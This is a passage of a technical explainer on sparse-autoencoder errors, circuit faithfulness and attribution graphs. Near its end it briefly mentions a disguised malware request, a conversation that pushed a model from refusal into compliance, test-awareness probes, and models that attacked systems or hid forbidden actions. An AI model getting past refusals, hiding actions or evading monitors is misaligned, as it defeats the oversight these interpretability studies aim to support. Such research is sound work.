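where $v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and the other symbols mean the same as before. Each latent and each error becomes a node, with a separate copy at every token position. A latent node holds one number, but an error node holds a whole vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Marks and colleagues studied these two models, with SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer.

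To find the nodes that matter for a task, they compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt). A metric $m$ measures the model's answer, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the clean prompt but $a$ takes its value from the patch prompt:

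$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{clean} \mid a = a_{patch}\big) - m(x_{clean}).$$

Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every node. Attribution patching approximates all the effects at once by assuming that $m$ is linear in $a$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean}).$$

For latent $i$, the gradient is $\nabla_x m \cdot v_i$, and for the error it is simply $\nabla_x m$. The approximate effect of a whole activation therefore splits exactly into contributions from its latents and its error:

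$$\nabla_x m \cdot \Delta x = \sum_i (\nabla_x m \cdot v_i)\,\Delta z_i + \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta e.$$

In the earlier example, the activation $(4, 3, 1)$ consists of a latent with direction $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and value 5, plus an error of $(0, 0, 1)$. Suppose that on the patch prompt the latent falls to 4 and the error grows to $(0, 0, 2)$, and that the gradient is $(0.5, 0, 1)$. The latent contributes $0.4 \times (-1) = -0.4$ and the error contributes $1 \times 1 = 1$, so the error has the larger effect although it is much shorter. An error that is the same on both prompts contributes zero, whatever its length.

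The linear assumption can fail badly. If $m$ is zero until $a$ exceeds 1 and then rises with a slope of 1, moving $a$ from 0.5 to 3 raises $m$ by 2. The gradient at 0.5 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. The gradient is 1 at eight of them, so the estimate is $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$, which is correct. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most latents and errors but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients.

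The circuit $C$ consists of all nodes whose average effect exceeds a chosen threshold in size. To test it, the researchers ablate every other node, which here means replacing its value with its average over the dataset at the same token position. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $\emptyset$ is the model with all nodes ablated, and each $m$ is an average over prompts. If the full model scores 6, the fully ablated model scores 1, and the circuit scores 4, faithfulness is $(4-1)/(6-1) = 0.6$. The researchers also compute the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be near zero if the circuit contains all the parts that matter.

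### Subject–verb agreement with and without error nodes

The main test was subject–verb agreement in four sentence structures. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model must continue with "does" instead of "do", although the nearest noun is plural. With error nodes included, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half of the performance.

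Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because an error node contains far more information than a neuron, so they also ablated the error nodes. Without the residual-stream errors, the models' performance collapsed, and adding more latents to the circuit could not restore it to its normal level. Ablating only the attention and MLP errors did much less harm.

The quality of the SAEs for Pythia-70M helps to explain the difference:

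| Location of the SAEs | Variance unexplained | Rise in loss from using one reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

All three groups leave similar shares of variance unexplained, but the residual-stream errors do several times as much damage. If an SAE on the residual stream drops a direction, later layers lose all of it, whereas an error in an MLP output removes only part of what one block adds.

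In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Pythia-70M with three of the four sentence structures. They selected nodes with a different method, which replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients set by fixed rules for each type of layer. Removing residual-stream errors again did severe damage, and removing the others did milder damage. The finding therefore does not depend on how the researchers score nodes. It could still depend on the SAEs, since the replication used the ones Marks and colleagues had trained.

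The models need information from the latents to perform the task. Ablating a few latents from the circuit eliminated the models' performance, even with every error left in place. At least in the residual stream, the models also need something from the errors.

The errors may matter less on other tasks. This paper also introduced the biased classifier of professors and nurses that Muhamed and colleagues used. On a balanced set of biographies, the Pythia-70M version initially matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62%. The researchers switched off 55 latents that they judged irrelevant to the profession, then retrained the classifier's final layer on the original biased biographies. The classifier then matched gender 52% of the time, close to chance, and profession 93%. Gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so the classifier could have learned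 to use any clear sign of gender that remained in the errors. It did not, which suggests that the errors contained little easily usable information about gender.

### A score that favors bad autoencoders

In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues observed that circuits built with better SAEs attributed a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes, and they suggested using this share to measure SAE quality. But *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a report from the MATS research training program, points out that faithfulness for a given number of nodes can get worse as SAEs improve. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in the error, and the circuit gets all of that information by including one error node.

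If an SAE always returned the same vector, its error would contain all the variation in the activation. A circuit of error nodes alone would then have a faithfulness of 1 but explain nothing. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the effect goes through the error nodes.

The MATS researchers avoided the problem by leaving errors out of their circuits in Gemma 2 9B. They used only four SAEs, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. They trained a mask to select latents that together reproduce the model's preference between two answers, rather than scoring each latent separately. One of their circuits was 95% faithful with fewer than 20 latents. In a harder task, the model had to predict whether looking up a key in a Python dictionary would return a value or an error message. The mask found far more faithful circuits on this task than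 integrated gradients did, though they needed more latents.

This seems to conflict with the collapse in the smaller models, but the number of SAEs may explain the difference. Suppose each SAE preserves 95% of the signal for a task. After four SAEs, 81% of the signal remains, but after 26, the number of layers in Gemma 2 2B, only 26% does. Training the mask may also select latents that compensate for the missing errors, so it is worth checking whether the full model relies on the same latents. On subject–verb agreement, ablating random parts of a 55-latent circuit caused similar drops in the circuit and the full model, and ablating the entire circuit reduced the full model to chance.

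With so few SAEs, the circuits show which information the model needs at four points but not which layers computed it. Any step that relies on the error may fall between two SAEs.

### Restoring latents after removing the errors

In 2025, Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and two colleagues at AI Safety Camp, a research program, studied what the residual-stream errors contribute. Their post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* uses Gemma Scope SAEs to examine Gemma 2 2B on sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The most important errors occur at the last token before the verb.

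They computed faithfulness for each prompt and then averaged, and first found that some prompts gave values far outside the range from 0 to 1. On most of these prompts, the model hardly preferred the correct verb, so the denominator $m(M) - m(\emptyset)$ was close to zero. When they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model favored the correct verb by more than 4 logits, the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, which the average does not show.

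The correction does not apply directly to the results of Marks and colleagues, whose formula averages the metric before dividing. Suppose the ablated model scores 0 on two prompts, the full model scores 0.2 and 6, and the circuit scores 1 and 3. The per-prompt faithfulness values are 5 and 0.5, which average 2.75. Dividing the averages gives $2/3.1$, or 0.65, because the first prompt, on which the full model is uncertain, has little weight. With either formula, a single average can still hide the fact that a circuit works on only half the prompts.

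In their main experiment, Kutsyk and colleagues ablated the residual-stream errors at the last token in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13, even though all latents stayed in the model. The researchers then restored the most important latents in a range of layers to the values they have when the errors are present.

Restoring about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the details of the ablation. Attention moves information about the subject to the last token around layer 16, just before these layers, which include a latent for plural subjects. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect. So the errors seem to contribute to this task mostly through a small group of latents in the middle of the model.

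Ablating a few neighboring errors in the early layers did little harm, and faithfulness stayed above 0.8. Ablating all eight errors from layer 11 to layer 18 reduced it to about 0.3, a drop roughly 80% as large as the one from ablating the errors in 24 layers. Over ranges of eight layers, removing errors also did more damage than removing latents with a larger total score. One possible reason is that later layers can replace what a single missing error would have supplied, but not if they lose their own errors too. The researchers warn that such self-repair makes all ablation results hard to interpret.

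When the researchers set errors to zero instead of their average, restoring 100 latents per layer range brought faithfulness to 1.0 at layers 16 to 19. This is puzzling because zero should be a less natural value than the average, and it did more harm when they ablated a few neighboring errors without restoring any latents. The size of the recovery therefore depends partly on what replaces the error.

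### Explanations for the recovery

Kutsyk and colleagues began with the hypothesis that the errors contain unfinished steps in the computation of later latents. This builds on Anthropic's idea of cross-layer superposition, in which a model can spread the computation of one feature over several layers. Suppose layer 16 writes $(3, 0)$ into the residual stream and layer 17 adds $(0, 4)$. The finished feature is $(3, 4)$, and an SAE after layer 17 can learn a latent for it. After layer 16, the stream contains only $(3, 0)$, which ends up in the error if the SAE there has no latent for it. Ablating the error would then prevent the later latent from reaching its proper value, and restoring that latent would repair the damage.

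The recovery fits this account, but it was incomplete and required many latents, not just the one for plural subjects. The hypothesis would have been refuted if restoring latents had done nothing, but the recovery doesn't confirm it, because inserting the correct information about the subject at layer 18 should help regardless of what the missing errors had contained.

It is also unclear why an SAE would not learn the unfinished part. In the example, $(3, 0)$ appears every time the subject is plural, so it is a regular direction like any other. A commenter on the post suggested that such intermediate results might be weak and occupy several dimensions. An SAE would then need several latents to represent them and would gain little accuracy. In that case, cross-layer superposition would explain why some features are missing from the dictionary, and the unfinished steps would not add a fourth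 component to the three that Engels and colleagues proposed for the error.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the errors contain ordinary features for which the SAEs have no latents. Kutsyk and colleagues found this unsatisfying because errors in the circuit mainly influence the errors of later layers and connect much more weakly to latents. If the errors share a feature, about 12 SAEs in a row must have failed to learn it, even though verb agreement is very common in text.

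This objection is weaker than it seems, because Engels and colleagues' regressions already suggested that SAEs at neighboring layers omit the same directions. Any direction that both SAEs omit automatically creates a strong connection between their errors.

A second alternative explanation is that the errors contain redundant features, left over from early in training, which the model still uses alongside better ones. The researchers doubt this because ablating the errors does more damage than they would expect if these features were only a side mechanism. Part of the computation may also run through the errors all the way to the output, bypassing the restored latents, which could explain why faithfulness stayed below 1 in most versions.

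The commenter's more basic objection was that the errors might contain no useful information about the sentence, and removing them might just move the activation away from anything the model normally encounters. The MLPs that compute the plural latent would then fail because their input is unusual, and restoring the latent would help in this case too. The commenter proposed testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, since damage from only the nonlinear part would favor this explanation.

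Kutsyk replied that swapping in the error from the opposite prompt makes the model favor the opposite verb. An error that only kept the activation in a normal range would not push the answer in a specific direction. The commenter agreed that this greatly weakens the objection, though both effects could be present.

The reply shows that the errors contain information about the subject's number, but not that the dictionary is missing a feature. If an SAE's latent for plural subjects is always 20% too weak, the missing 20% is in the error, and swapping errors moves the model toward the other verb. Introduced error can therefore be specific to the prompt and useful to the model.

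To test their hypothesis, the researchers tried to train a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers and reconstructs them all from one shared set of latents. A crosscoder could show whether the plural latent at layer 18 has earlier forms that separate SAEs miss. Too many of its latents were dead for the analysis to go ahead, so the hypothesis remains untested.

Hua also looked for logical combinations of features in the error. The prompts were statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". Linear probes had to detect, for example, whether either Alice was the speaker or the statement was correct, but not both. The probes did better on the error than on the reconstruction, which seemed to support the idea that the error contains such combinations. But probes for simple properties also did better on the error than on the reconstruction, and even better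 than on the full activation, which contains everything in the error. On a wider range of datasets, this advantage over the full activation disappeared when Hua trained the probes with logistic regression instead of a standard neural-network optimizer. Poor training settings probably caused the original result.

### Errors frozen at their original values

Researchers can also freeze the error instead of removing it. They record the error when the full model runs on the clean prompt, then insert that vector while they ablate other nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes this approach, and its fraction of variance unexplained ranges from 0.06 to 0.53 depending on the layer. Freezing keeps activations closer to their normal range, which avoids much of the damage the commenter worried about. But at the worst layer, over half of the variance comes from the full model's run, regardless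 of what the circuit computes.

Freezing also blocks the effects that would normally pass through the error. If an ablation changes a later activation by $\Delta x = \Delta\hat{x} + \Delta e$, only $\Delta\hat{x}$ gets through. Suppose that every SAE puts 80% of some signal in its latents and 20% in its error, and that an ablation early in the model removes the signal completely. The first frozen error puts 20% of it back. The next SAE passes on 80% of that and adds another 20% from its own frozen error, for a total of 36%. After $n$ SAEs, the restored share is

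$$1 - 0.8^n,$$

which is 89% for ten SAEs. An important node could therefore look almost irrelevant, because the frozen errors rebuild what its ablation removed.

Deleting the errors has the opposite bias, since a signal that nobody ablated shrinks to $0.8^n$ of its strength, or 11% after ten SAEs. Recomputing each error from the current activation avoids both distortions:

| Treatment of the error | Signal left after ten SAEs, no ablation | Signal left after ten SAEs, early ablation |
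|---|---|---|
| Delete | 11% | 0% |
| Freeze | 100% | 89% |
| Recompute | 100% | 0% |

Recomputed errors give the right total effect, but they still hide the part of the mechanism that runs through them.

With frozen errors, faithfulness also depends on the baseline. Suppose the full model scores 6, the circuit with frozen errors 5, the frozen errors alone 2, and a model without latents or errors 0. The circuit's faithfulness is $5/6$, or 0.83, if the baseline is 0, and this counts the errors' contribution as part of the circuit's. It falls to $(5-2)/(6-2)$, or 0.75, if the baseline is the score of the errors alone. That score of 2 is the most informative of the four, because it measures how much of the task the errors can do without any latents.

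### Neuron circuits without an error term

Circuits made of neurons need no error node, because neurons are the model's own units and together account for its activations exactly. Transcoders only approximate the model, as SAEs do, so they also leave an error. The usual objections to neurons are that a circuit needs too many of them and that few have a clear meaning. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of neurons and SAE latents from Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Neurons from the agreement circuits averaged 30, compared with 62 for latents.

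*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the first objection. It finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents, and introduces a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through these neurons. Different definitions of a neuron may explain much of the disagreement. Marks and colleagues counted every coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream. Features are more likely to line up with MLP neurons than with residual stream coordinates, because each MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input and a residual stream coordinate does not.

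*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training models with most connections set to zero so that their neurons are easier to understand. Many neurons in the resulting circuits respond to simple properties, such as how deeply a list is nested. Replacing all neurons outside a circuit with their average activations preserved performance on the task, while deleting the few inside it severely damaged it. The method requires training a new model, so it does not explain the errors SAEs make on existing ones.

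A neuron circuit can also be perfectly faithful and still contain neurons that nobody can describe. The unexplained part of the computation is spread across those neurons instead of collected in an error node. Researchers can examine and ablate each neuron separately, whereas an error node combines hundreds or thousands of dimensions in a single vector.

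## Attribution graphs built from transcoders with error nodes

An SAE describes an activation at one point in a model, so a circuit built from SAEs has to account for the computation between those points. Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate how latents affect one another, because MLPs are nonlinear and the effect of one latent on another depends on what else is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced the MLPs with transcoders. The connections between latents are then linear on any given prompt, and researchers can draw them as an attribution graph. The graph includes the transcoders' errors as error nodes.

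### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP from its input. A cross-layer transcoder has latents at every layer, and each latent can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later layers. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, the latents $a^\ell$ and the prediction $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

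$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimizes the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues call the latents "features".

They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The largest one for the research model had 10 million latents across all layers. It had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active latents per token, or roughly five per layer. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million latents, an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active latents per token. These errors are averaged over layers and measured on MLP outputs, so they are not directly comparable with the FVUs of SAEs on the residual stream.

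### Replacement models

The simplest test of a transcoder is to replace every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. They tested it on prompts for which the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes tokens that are too easy to predict. The two models' top predictions matched on about 50% of these prompts.

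This is a demanding test because errors compound. The error at one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on activations from the original model. By the later layers, its inputs are unlike any in its training data.

To stay closer to the original, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It keeps the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalization layers at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. It also adds back whatever the transcoder missed. At each layer and token, the MLP output becomes

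$$\hat{y}^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell, \qquad \varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell.$$

The error nodes of the graph carry these vectors $\varepsilon^\ell$.

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on that one prompt, but only because it is built to. It would match even if its transcoders always returned zero. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

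### Edges and error nodes

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the value of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the output of $s$ feeds the encoder of $t$, directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. The input to each latent, before its activation function, is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges.

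Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers tracing an output backward cannot continue past them. The part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct is a constant vector in the graph, although in the original model it depends on earlier layers.

This design can also break up connected computations. Kutsyk and colleagues found that SAE errors in their circuits mainly influence the errors of later layers. If transcoder errors behave the same way, an attribution graph would show one chain of unexplained steps as several unrelated sources.

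### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from latents and how much from errors. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, through paths of any length, is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I.$$

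Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) use the same scores in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They define the replacement score as the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through latents. The completeness score is the share of a node's inputs that come from latents or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

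Take a graph in which the output draws 0.7 of its input from latent $A$ and 0.3 from an error node. Latent $A$ draws 0.6 of its own input from a token and 0.4 from another error node. Only one path leads from the token to the output, so the replacement score is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. The other 0.58 starts at the errors, with 0.30 reaching the output directly and 0.28 passing through $A$. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and $A$ has a weight of 0.7:

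$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{1.12}{1.7} \approx 0.66.$$

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because a single error node on a path excludes the whole path. If 80% of every node's input came from latents or tokens, completeness would be 0.8 at any depth. The replacement score would be $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for paths with two edges and $0.8^5 = 0.33$ for paths with five.

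This probably explains why cross-layer transcoders score so much better than per-layer ones on replacement but not on completeness. Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one example prompt, and average path lengths for another. Raising completeness to the power of the path length comes close to the replacement score:

| Transcoder (10 million latents) | Completeness | Average path length (other prompt) | Completeness to that power | Replacement |
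|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The agreement may be partly luck, since the numbers come from two different prompts. These scores also describe a single graph, not typical performance. When the researchers averaged over 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement, and adding latents gave large but diminishing gains.

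Shorter paths can raise the replacement score even where they misrepresent the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to latents in layer 1 and hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthened each other over several layers. If the original model contains this loop, the cross-layer graph describes the model less accurately despite its better score.

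Another weakness is that the scores use absolute values. Suppose a latent receives +5 and −4 from two other latents and +1 from an error node. Its total input is 2, and half of that comes from the error. In the scores, the error's share is only one tenth, because the +5 and −4 both count in full even though they nearly cancel.

Finally, the full graphs are too large to read, and the ones that people examine explain less. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output and counts the rest as error. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell as follows:

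| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams in publications contain even fewer nodes, and the researchers deliberately did not score them. These diagrams often leave out latents that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that marks the prompt as a math problem. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate this simplification and reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on subgraphs of two circuits that name capitals.

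### Computation that the scores do not count

A graph with no error nodes could still miss the important part of a computation. Because attention patterns stay fixed, the graph includes the information that attention moves between tokens but not the reason it moved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", and the model predicted "Sally". The graph leads directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output and does not show why the model attended to that word. It probably did so because the word came after "Aunt", which is how attention heads in simpler models solve the same task.

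The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. The completeness score does not reflect this gap, because fixed attention patterns are not error nodes. Anthropic has since extended the method to explain attention patterns.

The graphs also omit inactive latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that promote declining to answer, and the latents for well-known people suppress them. The model's answer to a question about Michael Jordan depends on these "can't answer" latents being off, but the graph has no nodes for them. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

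### Tests on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it gives only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, researchers change latents in that model and check whether the effects match the graph. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in turn. A latent's influence in the graph predicted the change in the model's output better than its strength or its direct edge to the output. For pairs of latents, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

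A harder test is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the effects in the local replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. If the predicted effects had the best possible length, a cosine of 0.8 would give an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. At this stage, the two models therefore differed mostly in the direction of the effect rather than its size.

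The differences then compounded from layer to layer. The directions drifted apart gradually, but the sizes were sometimes far off, especially for large dictionaries. The researchers suspect this is because the normalization denominators were fixed, since normalization would otherwise keep activations from growing out of control. The error nodes may also contribute, since they are frozen and do not respond to the change.

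Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did not help here. For changes to latents in earlier layers, the largest dictionaries also showed signs of slightly worse directions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned different mechanisms from the model's own, and that the difference would show up only on unusual inputs.

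These results seem at odds with the case studies, in which interventions usually worked as expected, but those interventions were much less precise. The researchers typically changed a whole group of latents and looked only at the direction of the effect. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Setting latents to zero was often not enough to change an output, so they had to set them to a negative multiple of their original value. They suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism, so other parts of the model keep supplying the same information.

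Some of the agreement is also automatic. If the graph has an edge from $A$ to $B$ and the intervention covers the layers between them, weakening $A$ must change $B$ by the predicted amount, because the graph and the intervention use the same fixed weights. The effects after $B$ are the informative part of the experiment.

### Prompts that the method can and cannot explain

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is only loosely related to the share of influence from error nodes, because a graph can also fail due to fixed attention patterns or complexity, and it can succeed despite many error nodes if those nodes lie outside the part of interest.

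One success is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the latents for naming a capital largely unaffected. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California latents from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, whatever the error nodes contain.

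The clearest failure involves a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused it, but almost all of the graph's nodes on the request's tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal latents. This did not surprise them, since the prompt looked little like the transcoder's training text, but unusual prompts like this are among those that safety researchers most want to explain.

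The researchers attribute part of the error to dictionaries that are too small. They add that even perfect latents would leave a gap, because people's short descriptions are usually too coarse to predict exactly when a latent is active.

### Later graphs

The interpretability company Goodfire replicated the method on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and Michael Hanna and colleagues showed in 2023 which MLP neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents, 79 of them active per token. The replacement model reached a token accuracy of 59%, comparable to the 50% for the 18-layer model.

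The graph contained latents for large numbers, some of which respond just before the largest number in a series. But most did not work like the neurons, which adjust to the starting year. The most influential latent promoted later years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another latent was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, so the transcoder may need many such latents to cover all years. The transcoder seems to have divided the computation differently from the model. Goodfire chose especially clear latents from the graph of a single prompt, so others may work more like the neurons.

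Der and colleagues adapted the graphs to long conversations. They trained SAEs on the average activation over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) at four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each node stands for a latent in one turn instead of at one token. A conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens therefore has about 5,000 possible nodes, compared with 128,000 with ordinary SAEs. These graphs use SAEs instead of transcoders, so the connections again have to be estimated with gradients.

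They calculated both scores for 300 conversations with three kinds of SAE: turn-averaged, per-token, and a "nested" design in which half of the latents also learn to reconstruct the turn's average. The nested SAEs scored highest and the turn-averaged ones lowest. A smaller reconstruction error does not guarantee a more complete graph, since at the layer where they compared the designs, the nested SAE had a slightly larger error on individual tokens than the per-token SAE (16.7% against 16.2% of the activation's squared length).

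Both scores also rose as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the computation may spread over more latents. Meanwhile, the edges got worse at predicting the effects of interventions, so a higher score can accompany a less accurate graph.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the method to image generators. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture over several steps. FLUX.1 schnell, the main model in the study, processes the text and the image in two connected streams, and the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each stream in 16 of its layers. Each graph explains the input to one latent at one position and one step. As in language models, error nodes make the contributions add up exactly by construction.

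The transcoders for the text stream had twice the error, or needed several times as many active latents, when they were not given the current step as an input. The MLPs receive no separate signal for the step, but their inputs change as the picture forms. Part of the larger error therefore came from the transcoder's design rather than from too small a dictionary.

These graphs also have "truncation-error" nodes, which collect the contributions of latents that Mazur and colleagues did not trace back to their sources. An image has so many positions that tracing every latent would take too long, so they stop after at most 1,000 tracing steps, about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. More computing time would shrink the truncation-error nodes, but only better transcoders would shrink the ordinary error nodes.

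They keep all ordinary error nodes during pruning, so a graph can't look more complete just because its errors were removed. But they first sum the error's contributions across all positions, so +5 at one place in the image and −5 at another give a combined node of zero.

### Claims that a model lacks a mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in particular cases. Error nodes do little to weaken such claims, since nothing in them could change the result of a successful intervention. They do much more to weaken the claim that a model lacks a mechanism because no graph contains it, since the mechanism may be in the part that the graph does not explain.

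In the study of rhyming poems, for example, Haiku often activated latents for words that could end the second line of a couplet before it wrote that line, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Changing these latents changed the line. The researchers found such latents in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned a word that the transcoder had no latent for, and the graphs cannot distinguish between these two cases.

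Der and colleagues found a case where the choice of dictionary determined whether a mechanism was visible. Over a 14-turn conversation, a user pushed the model from refusal to compliance and finally to repetitive nonsense. In the turn-averaged graph, the nonsense traced back to a latent for attempts to override safety rules. The per-token SAEs had no latent specifically for such attempts, and their graph led instead to latents for chemical names and JSON. Someone who saw only this graph could have concluded that the model had not recognized the manipulation. This is one hand-picked conversation, and a language model wrote the latent descriptions.

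A simple calculation shows how little a negative result may prove. Suppose that a mechanism is as likely to exist as not, and that a graph reveals it half the time if it does exist. If the graph does not contain it, the probability that it exists falls only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

More prompts help only if the failures are independent. A latent that is missing from the dictionary will be missing from every graph.

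A graph with a high replacement score can still miss an important mechanism. At a score of 0.61, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, and a very important mechanism could be part of that. At 0.99, only 1% does, but a mechanism that rarely operates could still be important on the few prompts where it does. At either score, a mechanism could also work through attention patterns or by keeping latents off, neither of which counts toward the score.

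Researchers can test a claim that a mechanism is absent more directly by looking for the information it would need. For example, to check whether a model detects that it is being tested, they could train a probe to distinguish tests from real use based on the model's full activations, including reconstruction errors. If the probe fails, the claim becomes more plausible, though the model might store the information in a form the probe cannot read. If the probe succeeds, researchers still have to find out whether the model uses the information.

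A complete explanation of a model would make such claims much easier to check, and for years producing one was the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had moved toward work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team moved partly because a complete explanation had proved difficult, but more urgently because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and several have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Its writers include Josh Engels, the first author of the main study of SAE dark matter.

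The new priorities at Anthropic include finding the causes of unwanted behavior and monitoring models for unstated misaligned intentions. An incomplete method can succeed at the first task if it identifies one cause and an intervention confirms it. Incompleteness is a bigger problem for monitoring, because the lack of an alarm is evidence that such intentions are absent only to the extent that the monitor can detect them.
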